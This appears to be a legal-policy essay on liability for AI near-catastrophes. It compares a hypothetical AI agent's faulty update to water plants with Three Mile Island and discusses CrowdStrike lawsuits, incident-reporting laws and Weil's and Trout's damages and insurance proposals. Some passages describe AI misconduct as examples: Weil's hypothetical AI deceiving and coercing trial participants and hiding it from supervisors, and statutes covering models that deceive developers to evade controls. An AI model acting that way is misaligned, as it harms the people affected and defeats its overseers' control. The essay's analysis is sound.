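| Claimant | Loss | Result at Three Mile Island | Likely result against the AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $6 million | Insurers paid some evacuees at once and settled with the rest in 1981 | Nothing in most states, unless the developer chooses to pay |
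| Businesses | $9 million | Nearby businesses settled; tourist businesses further away could not sue as a class | Easier proof of loss, but the same legal bar in most states |
| Cities | $4 million | Lost at trial level, then revived on appeal | Nothing for most emergency costs; a better claim for water systems they own |
| People alleging illness | Disputed | About 2,000 lost for lack of proof of dose | Nothing if they blame the water |
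| Frightened residents | Distress | No reported award for fear alone | Nothing in most states |
| Utilities | $6 million | GPU settled for rebates of up to $37 million | Whatever the contract allows |

### Proving fault without a fixed limit

The people who alleged radiation illness could prove breach by showing that radiation at the plant's boundary had exceeded federal limits, because the court adopted those limits as the standard of care. No American statute sets a comparable limit for AI developers, so a judge or jury would have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

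A court would usually start with industry custom, but custom would not settle the matter. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary standards could carry weight in court for the same reason, and give the example of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. That is plausible, but the framework is very general. It doesn't specify how many water plants should receive an update first, so each side's experts could claim that it supported them.

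Breach would therefore be harder to prove than it was in the 1990s. But a court might make a calculation that no Three Mile Island court made, comparing the cost of precautions with the expected loss. Suppose that a fault like this has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, that alarms and operators fail to stop it 1 time in 100, and that the resulting disaster would cost $2 billion. The $25 million contained incident then adds $500,000 a year to the expected loss, and the avoided disaster adds $400,000. If trying each update at one plant first and having a person approve large changes in dose would cost $700,000 a year, the developer was negligent to skip these precautions only if the court counts the avoided disaster.

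Some precautions cost so little that ordinary losses justify them, even without counting the risk of a disaster. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). If that is true, the ordinary losses from an outage were enough to justify the test.

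The developer might ask the court to use the federal limits on contaminants in drinking water as the standard of care. It would then argue that nobody breached a duty, because the water met those limits. This argument follows the 1995 duty ruling but is weaker, because the NRC's limits applied to the defendants' own releases. Drinking-water limits apply to the water a utility delivers and don't cover how a software company tests its updates.

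Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Whether federal law would block the claims

By late 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing negligence claims against AI developers, though such bills were pending. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot abolish a negligence claim by itself.

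An older statute about the customer's industry may be a bigger obstacle. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance, seeking compensation for hotels, replacement flights and lost wages. In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed their suit because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 prevents states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025) holds that the Act protects a software company as well as the airlines, even if the company sells the same software to other industries. The judge also thought liability would lead security companies to charge airlines more.

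The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Its decision, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), consists of the word "affirmed" and a reference to the court's rules. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The post argues that CrowdStrike has the better case under current law but that the law protects too many companies.

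Residents in the water case would probably avoid this problem. The federal Safe Drinking Water Act has no such clause about prices and services, and it preserves people's other legal rights. But if the same agent had grounded aircraft for three days, the stranded passengers would probably have had no claim, however careless the developer was. The Austin court treated injuries caused by the way an aircraft is flown differently. Passengers can still sue over those injuries, and airlines must carry insurance for them.

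### Households and businesses

Families who fled Three Mile Island had money within days because the Price-Anderson Act had already required the plant to carry insurance for the public. People affected by an AI incident could not count on the same, because no comparable law requires AI developers to carry such insurance, and they have no shared fund like the one nuclear operators must pay into after a large accident. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers nuclear-style pooling as a model for AI and notes that large insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. But some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

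A large developer could easily afford to pay the households' $6 million, and it might do so to protect its reputation. But it would have a good argument that it didn't have to. The cost of bottled water is a purely financial loss, so the economic loss rule would bar most of these claims, just as it might have barred the evacuees' claims if the insurers hadn't settled.

State law varies, though. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), an airline had to leave its terminal for twelve hours because a burning railway yard might explode. It never did, but New Jersey's highest court let the airline sue for lost business because the railway could have foreseen harm to that particular neighbour. California's highest court was stricter in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), refusing to compensate businesses that lost trade when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles suburb.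 The customers of six known utilities are an identifiable group, so they would have a reasonable case in New Jersey but a poor one in California.

Businesses would find it easier to prove their losses than the Lancaster shopkeepers did. The warning would have a map, a start time and an end time, so a café that closed for those three days could compare its takings with the week before. Losses from customers who stayed away for months afterwards would be hard to prove, as the shopkeepers' losses were. Some states would not compensate the café even if it proved its loss.

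Some businesses would turn to their own insurers, as United Airlines did after the CrowdStrike outage. United cancelled more than 1,600 flights and says its covered loss was $113.7 million. Under its policies, United had to cover the first $50 million itself, and it says seven insurers then paid their full limits. It is suing an eighth, Homesite, over the last $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

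In its own suit, Homesite alleges that United had already recovered some of the money from third parties and that the travel vouchers United gave passengers were "gestures of goodwill" that no law required (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

The Price-Anderson Act gave every defendant the same coverage, so claimants had a single source of money. After a software failure, each victim depends on its own insurance policy. A large airline can buy up to $200 million of cyber coverage and still be in court two years later. A café probably has only ordinary business insurance, which usually pays for lost trade only after physical damage, and households have no such coverage.

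### Cities that own their water systems

The rule that governments pay for emergencies out of taxes would apply to an AI incident as it did in Pennsylvania, so a city probably could not recover police overtime or the cost of handing out bottled water. It could repeat Pennsylvania's argument that the industry should pay, but no court in the Pennsylvania cases accepted it in a reported ruling.

Many American cities own their water systems, however. A city that flushes its pipes and replaces its control equipment is protecting its property, which is one of the theories the Third Circuit let Pennsylvania's governments pursue in 1983. If the city also bought the agent, its contract with the developer would give it a claim that Harrisburg never had against GPU, but would probably limit how much it could recover.

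### The utilities against the developer

GPU lost a $700 million reactor, sued Babcock & Wilcox for $4 billion and settled for rebates worth less than 1% of its claim. The utilities in the water case would be in a similar position, except that their plants are undamaged and their loss is only $6 million.

What business customers could recover would depend largely on their contracts. In its suit against CrowdStrike, for example, Delta says it lost more than $500 million, but its 2022 contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She thought two sophisticated companies could have agreed on different terms, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

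She let claims of gross negligence and computer trespass go forward, along with a narrowed claim of fraud. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes her view that Delta had alleged enough to state a claim for gross negligence, though she did not find that the allegations were true. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions". Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported to investors on the quarter that ended in April 2026.

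The trespass claim could matter a great deal for AI agents. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed its computers anyway. A utility might have set its agent to ask a person before changing a chemical dose. If the update removed that setting, the utility could argue that the developer altered its system without permission.

The developer would reply that nobody should let an agent control chemical doses unsupervised. CrowdStrike and Microsoft similarly blamed Delta's old systems for its slow recovery, and Delta did take five days to restore service, while American and United were nearly back to normal within three. GPU's own conduct likewise weakened its case against its reactor's designer.

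Suppose each of the six utilities lost $1 million, paid $200,000 a year for the agent and signed a contract limiting damages to one year's fees. Together they would recover $1.2 million. If the households, businesses and cities recovered nothing, the developer would pay less than 5% of the incident's $25 million cost. With a 1-in-50 chance of such a fault each year, its expected liability would be $24,000 a year, far too little to make the $700,000 precaution worth buying.

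CrowdStrike's accounts suggest that a developer would have other reasons to be careful. By April 2026, the company had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage, net of insurance. None of the known lawsuits had produced a judgment against it. Investors' lawsuits had failed, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* described the company's settlement offers to customers as "immaterial".

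### Whether the agent is a product

If a court treated the agent as a product, plaintiffs might not have to prove carelessness. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is responsible for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. American courts traditionally applied this rule to physical goods and have not agreed on how far it covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later settled.

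The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data.

Neither set of rules would help the people in the water case much. Strict liability in America generally excludes purely financial loss, and the European directive doesn't cover the cost of bottled water or a café's lost trade. The classification would matter far more if contaminated water had reached people's homes.

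### Illness and fear

People who blamed the water for an illness would lose faster than the Three Mile Island plaintiffs did, because the tests would show no dose. There could still be many of them, since surveys suggest that Americans have a stomach illness about 0.6 times a year. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 400,000 residents would fall ill during any three days. Some of them would have drunk the water just before the warning and would sincerely believe it had made them sick.

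If the chemical had got out, causation would have been much easier to prove than with cancer. Concentrated sodium hydroxide burns the mouth and throat almost immediately. Suppose local hospitals normally see one such burn every ten days, and twenty people arrive on the day of the fault. The expected daily number is 0.1, so the excess relative risk is 199, and the formula under which the radiation claims failed gives a 99.5% chance that the water caused any one of the burns. If an AI system caused harm slowly, for example through years of slightly wrong medical advice, causation would again be hard to prove, as it was in the cancer cases.

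The most promising injury claim may come from a kidney dialysis patient who never touched the water. Dialysis uses large amounts of water, so a clinic might have to close during the warning. A patient who missed treatment and ended up in hospital would have a physical injury with a clear date, and would not need to prove a dose. The developer could argue that the injury was too remote or that the clinic should have had another water supply. But a patient who won could also ask for punitive damages, which the household that bought bottled water could not do without a valid claim of its own.

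Claims based on fear alone would probably be worth no more than they were after the 1979 accident. In federal court, residents whose taps never carried contaminated water would be like the driver who gets home safely ahead of a reckless one, because the danger never reached them. They also could not get medical monitoring under Pennsylvania's test because they could not show exposure. One passenger who sued CrowdStrike complained of anxiety, chest pains and headaches, but the court dismissed her claim with the others without considering what her distress was worth.

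Residents would have one advantage over the neighbours of a nuclear plant, because AI claims face no federal definition of injury like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. Parents who had given a baby tap water an hour before the warning could therefore sue for distress in a state that allows such claims without physical injury. But the tests that found the water clean would make it harder to convince a court that the baby had been in danger.

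### Who holds the evidence

Radiation left traces that GPU did not control, such as in milk and on the state's dosimeters. But after an AI incident, most of the evidence may be in the developer's own logs. Tran argues that this kind of imbalance in control over evidence systematically disadvantages people who claim an AI system harmed them.

The imbalance would be smaller in the water case than in many others. The utilities' control systems would record every command and when it arrived, and their laboratories would have the water samples. Residents could probably prove what the agent did without the developer's help.

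Plaintiffs would need information from the developer to explain why the incident happened. Only the developer would have the full test results for the update, its earlier reports of similar faults and any staff warnings like Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox. Courts can order companies to hand over such records. In litigation about a data breach at Snowflake, a cloud storage company, a federal judge ordered Ticketmaster to produce material about its investigation and its spending on security, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. The judge also fined Ticketmaster $5,000 for abusing the process.

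Plaintiffs normally get these records only if their case survives to discovery. Delta's suit reached that stage, but the passengers' suit did not. The economic loss rule could therefore keep residents from seeing the evidence that the developer had been reckless.

Records can also disappear. Federal courts expect a company to keep relevant electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. A judge can tell the jury to assume that lost records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A warning to 400,000 people would make lawsuits foreseeable at once. If operators had instead corrected the dose without telling anyone, the developer might lawfully have deleted the logs a month later under a routine policy.

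### What reporting laws would give plaintiffs

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these laws would be less useful after a contained incident than they sound.

| Law | Main duties | Would it cover the water case? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Framework yes, for the largest developers; incident report probably not |
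| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report | Probably the same as California |
| EU AI Act | Keep automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months; report serious incidents, within two days for some failures of critical infrastructure | Logs yes, once the duty applies; incident report uncertain |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A simple fault that hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

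A developer whose agent nearly poisoned 400,000 people might have no duty to tell California about it, for much the same reason that Three Mile Island did not count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

A report would also be of limited use to a plaintiff. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A plaintiff might still be able to demand the developer's own copy, but only once a lawsuit was well under way.

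The published safety frameworks may help more. If a developer had promised to test updates in stages before they reached critical infrastructure and then sent this one to all six plants at once, residents could argue that it had failed to meet its own standard. A developer that removes sensitive passages from its published documents must keep the full text for five years, so the removed text should still be available if a court asks for it. But a developer can reduce this legal risk by promising less in its framework.

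The EU AI Act goes further on records by requiring high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in a water supply, to log events automatically. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone it until December 2027. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

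Pennsylvania gives people two years to sue over an injury, but a developer following the European minimum could delete its logs after six months, eighteen months before that deadline. The European definition of a serious incident also covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", so it might not cover the water case, where the utilities were back to normal in three days.

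The new Product Liability Directive gives injured Europeans the kind of help with proving their claims that the Three Mile Island plaintiffs badly wanted. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. American law has no general rule like that. But even that rule would not have saved most of the cancer claims, because the evidence made high doses very unlikely.

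### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A software scare in 2026 shows how a near-catastrophe can leave people with losses and nobody to sue. PHP2Shell is a pair of old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers found that attackers could combine the flaws to take over servers. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) described sites going offline that day while administrators installed the fixes. Banks in Japan also went offline.

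By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported widespread exploitation. However, a suspected China-linked attacker took control of 25 servers and entered a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

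A shop that closed its website for a day was in much the same position as a family that fled Three Mile Island, because both had spent money to avoid a danger that never reached them. But the family could claim from an insured power company, while the shop could look only to a small group of maintainers for compensation, and they give PHP away under a licence that disclaims liability.

*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the maintainers had known about the bug for two years. That resembles the warning from Davis-Besse, but it is weaker evidence of recklessness. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) says nobody fixed the PHP bugs that researchers found in 2024 because they seemed impossible to exploit. A security team working with AI found a way to exploit them in 2026.

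In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the response had been an overreaction. A defendant would ask the same question in court, as the Three Mile Island defendants might have asked it about people who fled from a hydrogen bubble that could not explode. The fair test is what a site's owner could reasonably have believed on 21 October. A bank had a strong reason to close its site for a few hours, while the owner of a site that held no private data could have risked keeping it open.

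A court could assess the danger from the PHP flaws more easily than the danger from the reactor accident, because anyone can set up a vulnerable server and attack it, while nobody could melt the core again to check how close the vessel had come to failing. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins within a week on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. The head of Trail of Bits, a security company, said its own unreleased attack worked against servers with ordinary settings. The danger may therefore have been greater than one would guess from the small number of known victims.

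Experts might test the water agent in the same way. They could connect the faulty version to a simulated plant and repeat the night of the update 1,000 times. If the dangerous dose got past the simulated alarms and operators in 10 of those runs, the estimated chance of disaster would be 1%, with a margin of error from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Nobody could supply such a figure for the containment at Three Mile Island. The estimate would be only as good as the simulation, and the experts would need the exact version of the agent that failed. The developer might have replaced that version the next morning without keeping a copy.

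## Proposals to make an AI near-catastrophe costly to its developer

In the water example, experts could estimate how likely the incident was to become a disaster, but American courts have no settled way to charge the developer for that risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to use punitive damages. Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, would make developers buy insurance against catastrophes. The main bills before Congress rely more on audits, fines and the power to stop a model's release.

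### Weil's punitive damages

Having to pay compensation deters a company only from harms it could pay for. A catastrophe might bankrupt an AI developer, exhaust its insurance or leave no working court to sue in. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) calls such risks uninsurable. Because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe like this, he proposes making the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused far more.

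He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

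Weil sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages. N is the expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable developer should have estimated it when training or deploying the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.

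EP and EA adjust the award for precautions that reduce both the risk of compensable injury and the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if halving the risk of the plaintiff's injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

Suppose that deception injured only 50 of the 100 participants, that simple dosing errors injured the other 50, and that precautions against deception do much more to prevent a catastrophe. EA is then 0.6.

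| Cause of injury | EP | Punitive damages per person | Total for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1 | $33.3 million | $1.67 billion |
| Dosing errors | 0.2 | $6.7 million | $0.33 billion |

The total is still $2 billion, but the developer would save five times as much by preventing the deception as by preventing the dosing errors.

The results also depend heavily on how a court measures CT. If the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the expected compensable harm would be $1 million rather than $10 million, and the formula would give each participant $200 million. The developer would pay $20 billion one time in ten, an average of $2 billion, which equals the risk it created. If the court instead used the $10 million of harm that actually occurred, the developer would pay $2 billion one time in ten, a tenth of what it should. Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests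 estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, which would make the awards too small whenever the smaller accident was unlikely.

Weil wants two other changes to the law. Courts would treat developing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, so a developer would be liable even if it had been careful. He thinks negligence would be too hard to prove while nobody knows which precautions would make these systems safe. Courts or legislatures would also have to drop the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness.

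### What the formula would have done at Three Mile Island

Weil's formula gives fairly modest awards for Three Mile Island. The table uses $15 billion as the assumed harm from a failed containment and the $42 million of settlements as the compensable harm. The chance of a meltdown cancels out because N and CT both depend on it.

| Chance that containment fails in a meltdown | Total punitive damages | Award to a family that spent $300 |
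|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $15 million | $107 |
| 1 in 100 | $150 million | $1,071 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.5 billion | $10,714 |

At 1 in 100, the punitive award is less than four times the family's loss, which the Supreme Court's limits might well allow.

But a plaintiff would first have had to win compensation. The people with tumours lost because they could not prove a dose, and liability without fault would not have changed that. The evacuees could prove what they had spent, but the economic loss rule might have barred their claims. If a court had rejected every claim except one family's $300, that family would have received the whole $150 million under the formula, or 500,000 times its loss. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would therefore also need to let people recover some purely financial losses, or let the state collect the money.

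The proposal might still have increased the 1981 settlement. The insurers paid $25 million even though their legal position on the economic losses was fairly strong, and they would probably have paid more to avoid a possible $150 million award.

Weil's test also avoids a problem with the evidence at Three Mile Island, where engineers did not work out until 1993 how close the reactor vessel had come to failing. A jury would ask what the operator should have known about the risk before the accident, so neither the false alarm over the hydrogen bubble nor the later discovery of melted fuel would directly change the award.

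It would also give the operator a reason to pay for safety measures that protect only the public, such as a stronger containment.

Whether the formula would have applied depends on what counts as uninsurable. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the limit of current insurance policies at about $10 billion, though he had used $1 trillion in his original paper. A $15 billion nuclear disaster would be uninsurable at the $10 billion threshold but not at the $1 trillion one. Weil would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could show it had bought more cover.

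### Objections and Weil's replies

Weil's example would give participants punitive damages 200 times their compensation, far above the single-digit ratios the Supreme Court usually accepts. He points out that some precedents support high multiples and argues that a statute would give companies fair warning, but concedes that courts are unlikely to make the change on their own. Fair warning would solve only part of the problem, because the Court has also said that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and those people would bear most of the $1 trillion loss.

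A jury would also have to estimate a very small probability of an enormous loss. If human extinction is valued at $10 million for each of eight billion lives, a 1-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $80 billion, and a 1-in-100-million chance is an expected loss of $800 million. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100, and the difference could determine whether a developer stays in business.

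Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He adds that regulators have to make the same estimate before anyone has seen how the system fails. The second reply is good, but the first fails when awards exceed what a company can pay. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, which is also all the developer has. If half of juries award $1 billion and half award $19 billion, the average award is correct, but the developer pays only $5.5 billion on average.

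The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving juries less discretion by tying punitive damages to a checklist of dangerous features. Weil thinks that formula is arbitrary and that many of the features, such as a system's ability to improve itself, are matters of degree. He would accept a simpler statutory formula if someone could design a good one.

Another objection is that a developer might prevent only the small incidents that lead to lawsuits. For example, it could train a system never to deceive trial participants without making it less likely to cause a catastrophe. Under the formula, preventing some of the small incidents would not reduce total punitive damages, because each remaining plaintiff would receive a larger share. But preventing all of them would eliminate punitive damages, and Weil admits that this worries him.

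Some dangers may produce no near misses before a catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil estimates how many near misses his proposal needs. If 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure, or $10 trillion if that limit is $10 billion. If only ten occur, the damages can cover $100 billion, a tenth of the loss in his clinical trial example. In that case, he says, governments might need to approve models before release, much as they approve drugs.

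Liability is also poorly suited to indirect harm. If one company's release leads a rival to rush out an unsafe model, holding the first company responsible would not be feasible, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if the gain in safety was smaller than the added cost of insuring them against injury. This objection is serious for common, minor injuries but weaker against a proposal about catastrophes, where even a small gain in safety could be worth a great deal.

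### Trout's insurance scheme

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability scheme modeled on the nuclear industry. It would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause "or easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. After such an event, the developer alone would be liable to the public, even if it had not been careless. The law would cap its liability and require it to carry insurance.

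Trout's trigger resembles the NRC's test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, but it doesn't require the disaster to have happened. The NRC refused to find such an occurrence at Three Mile Island because too little radiation had escaped. Under Trout's wording, it would have had to decide whether a large release could easily have happened. The plaintiffs could have pointed to the melting core, the hydrogen explosion and the stuck valve, and the defendants to the Kemeny commission's view that the containment would very probably have held even in a complete meltdown.

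The word "easily" could therefore have led to another refusal. In 1980 the commissioners rejected a scenario about a child at the site boundary because it was too far from what had happened, and they might have rejected a scenario about a broken containment for the same reason. Trout suggests that the criteria could include specific technical failures and threats to critical infrastructure, and these would work better. If the rules had listed "melting of more than a tenth of the core", Three Mile Island would have qualified, although nobody could have confirmed it until a camera went into the reactor in 1982. For AI, the rules might list a case in which an agent sends a dangerous command to a water plant and only the last safeguard stops it.

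Even a favourable finding would have changed little for the plaintiffs. In the early cases the defendants agreed not to dispute fault, and in the 1990s they conceded that they had exceeded the radiation limits. The cancer plaintiffs would still have had to prove what made them ill. The evacuees would have benefited only if the statute had also covered purely financial losses.

Trout's scheme would make a near-catastrophe costly to the developer mainly by raising its insurance premium. Suppose a developer must carry $200 billion of cover, and its insurer estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a loss that large. The premium would have to be at least $20 million a year. If a contained incident led the insurer to raise its estimate to 1 in 1,000, the premium would rise to at least $200 million. The developer would pay an extra $180 million a year, even if the incident had injured nobody.

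### The argument over a liability cap

Weil opposes copying the Price-Anderson liability cap for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because the public bears any loss above the limit. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make the most capable AI systems safe. A cap would therefore remove one incentive for caution without strict safety rules to replace it.

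Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps what a company can lose. If a developer has $50 billion and causes $1 trillion of harm, unlimited liability would still yield only $50 billion, while a $200 billion cap with compulsory insurance would yield four times as much. He also argues that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. But Weil wants developers to delay a release if the expected harm exceeds the benefits, so he would see some of that lost activity as a success.

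Trout has the stronger argument about compensation, provided the insurance exists, but it doesn't yet exist on anything like the scale needed. If policies stop at about $10 billion, a law requiring $200 billion of cover would work as a ban, and a law requiring $10 billion would leave most of the cost of a catastrophe out of the premiums.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers for risks that no insurer will take, in return for compulsory fees based on risk. Officials would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that encourages honesty by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers would have to pay even if there were no accident, near miss or lawsuit. The size of the fees would depend entirely on experts' estimates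 of risks that nobody has observed.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another option, shared residual liability, under which leading AI companies would jointly cover whatever part of a catastrophic loss the responsible company couldn't pay. This is meant to give them a reason to monitor one another. Reactor owners face similar assessments under Price-Anderson, up to the cap. But other owners paid nothing after Three Mile Island, and a contained AI incident would probably cost a developer's rivals nothing either.

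### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes. It can also make a company safer if the insurer inspects it, sets conditions or charges more for risky behaviour. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance makes companies safer on balance, and notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking or the hiding of information.

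He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers' complaints already push companies to fix ordinary product faults. He argues that leading AI companies have reasons to take too much risk. They are racing for market share, many of their founders are overconfident, and "an AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, not only that of the company responsible.

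Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few large developers to carry insurance, and only against catastrophes. One specialised insurer, ideally owned by those developers, would cover them all. A captive, which is an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks, would not satisfy the requirement. With no competitors, the specialised insurer could pay for safety research and set strict conditions without losing customers. Trout's employer sells AI insurance but did not fund the study.

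His main evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability cover for reactors, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. A second insurer, owned by electricity companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which does its own inspections. When one company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

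That is good evidence that an industry body can change how plants are run. It is weaker evidence about the effect of liability insurance by itself. Insurance pools had covered American reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island, but they did not prevent the false leak tests or the accident. The industry created INPO only after the accident, when the NRC was also tightening its rules and owners had seen a competitor lose a $700 million reactor. It is hard to separate the effect of insurance from the effects of those changes.

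INPO also collects safety lessons and passes them to plant owners. A similar body could have sent Bert Dunn's warning about Davis-Besse to every company with a similar reactor. Of the proposals in this debate, a shared insurer with that job seems the most likely to have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, though it would not have increased the neighbours' compensation.

AI insurers would have little experience to draw on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that AI incidents are becoming less frequent per use while the largest losses are growing. A typical story in 2022 was about an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2026, families were bringing a growing number of wrongful death suits. The paper warns that rare disasters could come to account for most of the expected loss, in which case an insurer could learn little about the right price from a long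 record of small claims.

Companies seldom had to disclose cyberattacks other than breaches of personal data, so cyber insurers also struggled to learn how often such attacks happened or what they cost, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Mandatory reporting of near misses would help AI insurers set prices, but only if they could see the reports.

Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs they create. If the economic loss rule blocks most claims after a contained incident, a liability insurer has little to pay and little reason to charge for that kind of incident.

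### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of these bills, has sponsors from both parties. It has been before House committees since 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger companies would have heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, and the largest would have to let a licensed outside organisation assess them continuously.

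The bill treats near-catastrophes more seriously than California's law does. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says a critical safety incident would include theft of model weights, loss of control, and deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that none of these requires anyone to be hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident. The water case might still fall outside the definition if it was a simple fault rather than a loss of control.

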